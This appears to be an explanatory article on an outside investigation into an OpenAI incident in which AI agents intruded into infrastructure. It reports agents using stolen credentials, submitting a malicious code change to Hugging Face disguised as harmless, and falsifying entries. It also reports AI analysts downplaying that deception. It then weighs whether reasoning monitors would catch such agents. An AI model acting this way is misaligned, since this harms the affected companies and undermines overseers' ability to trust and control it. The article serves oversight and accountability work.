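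OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first notes between agents in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even within that period, the investigators saw little from before 7 July. OpenAI had replaced the compromised Artifactory service with an empty one on 6 July, and the investigators received only one transcript from before the change.

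The investigators answered seven agreed questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. They left out three of the questions METR wants investigations to answer: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had shut down the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators also couldn't re-run it to test whether the impossible tasks or the messages from other agents had caused the behaviour.

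OpenAI's handling of the incident was also outside the scope. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. For now, the public has only the company's account of why its staff let the run continue on 27 June.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 direct excerpts of reasoning text in their private version, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

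### How reliable the AI analysts were

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a three-million-token transcript, and 1,300 transcripts of that length would take roughly a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The investigators tried to spot-check the analysis but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

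Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A later search designed to find them identified 96 affected transcripts but missed some known cases.

Other mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. In one run, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that summarised the run didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

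This kind of mistake is more worrying because it doesn't average out. If a model analyzing transcripts often adopts the point of view of the agent it reads about, having it read more transcripts or adding a second copy of it will tend to repeat the bias. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may make the agents' reasoning seem more innocent, or their cooperation more impressive, than it was. They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

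Some findings depend more on the model's judgement than others. A person can check whether a message appears in a particular transcript, and OpenAI's exact times were an outside check on the timeline. The model's bias could affect the descriptions of the agents' motives and teamwork much more. People could have measured that bias by reading random excerpts before seeing the model's summaries, and a model from another developer might not have shared it. The investigators believe that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

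### Would newer monitoring have caught it?

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning text to more of its training and testing. OpenAI claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company publishes no results to support this claim about how the detector performs on past records.

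A monitor that read the agents' reasoning text could well have noticed what they were doing. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and they wrote openly about their actions. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning text and found none.

But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A new incident is harder to recognise than a past one because the agents may behave differently or write less openly.

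OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate could have produced hundreds of false alarms. Staff can also respond wrongly to a correct alarm, as the decision of 27 June shows. To prevent this, OpenAI's new procedure requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule should have stopped the run if it had been applied on 27 June. If false alarms are common, though, staff will be under pressure to dismiss them quickly.

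For a convincing test, OpenAI would need to run a fixed version of the monitor on all the records from those days, including harmless runs, in the order agents produced them. It could then report when the first useful alarm came and how many false ones came before it. It could also show the alarms to responders who didn't know which were real, and repeat the test on incidents the monitor's designers hadn't studied.

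In a related experiment, OpenAI ran Codex's automated reviewer on some of the runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and doesn't report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

### The dispute over independence

Critics object that OpenAI had too much control over the inquiry. The company set the dates, supplied the data, could redact the report and decided whether the investigators could return. Anyone who hopes to investigate the next incident also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Some critics argue that three people were too few for an incident of this size, and that a model from the same family as the models under investigation should not have analysed the evidence. They would prefer investigators whose access doesn't depend on the company's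 consent.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew their work could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. The investigators also credit OpenAI with answering their questions openly and sharing more data on request, and they regard the exercise as an excellent precedent.

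The published report contains findings that are awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified entries and an account of the agents' motives that differs from the company's. This suggests that OpenAI didn't dictate the conclusions. The investigators' admission casts more doubt on the report's tone and emphasis than on its figures, because they explain how they got most of the figures, but readers can't see which sentences they softened. A third party could resolve some of this doubt by comparing the private and published versions.
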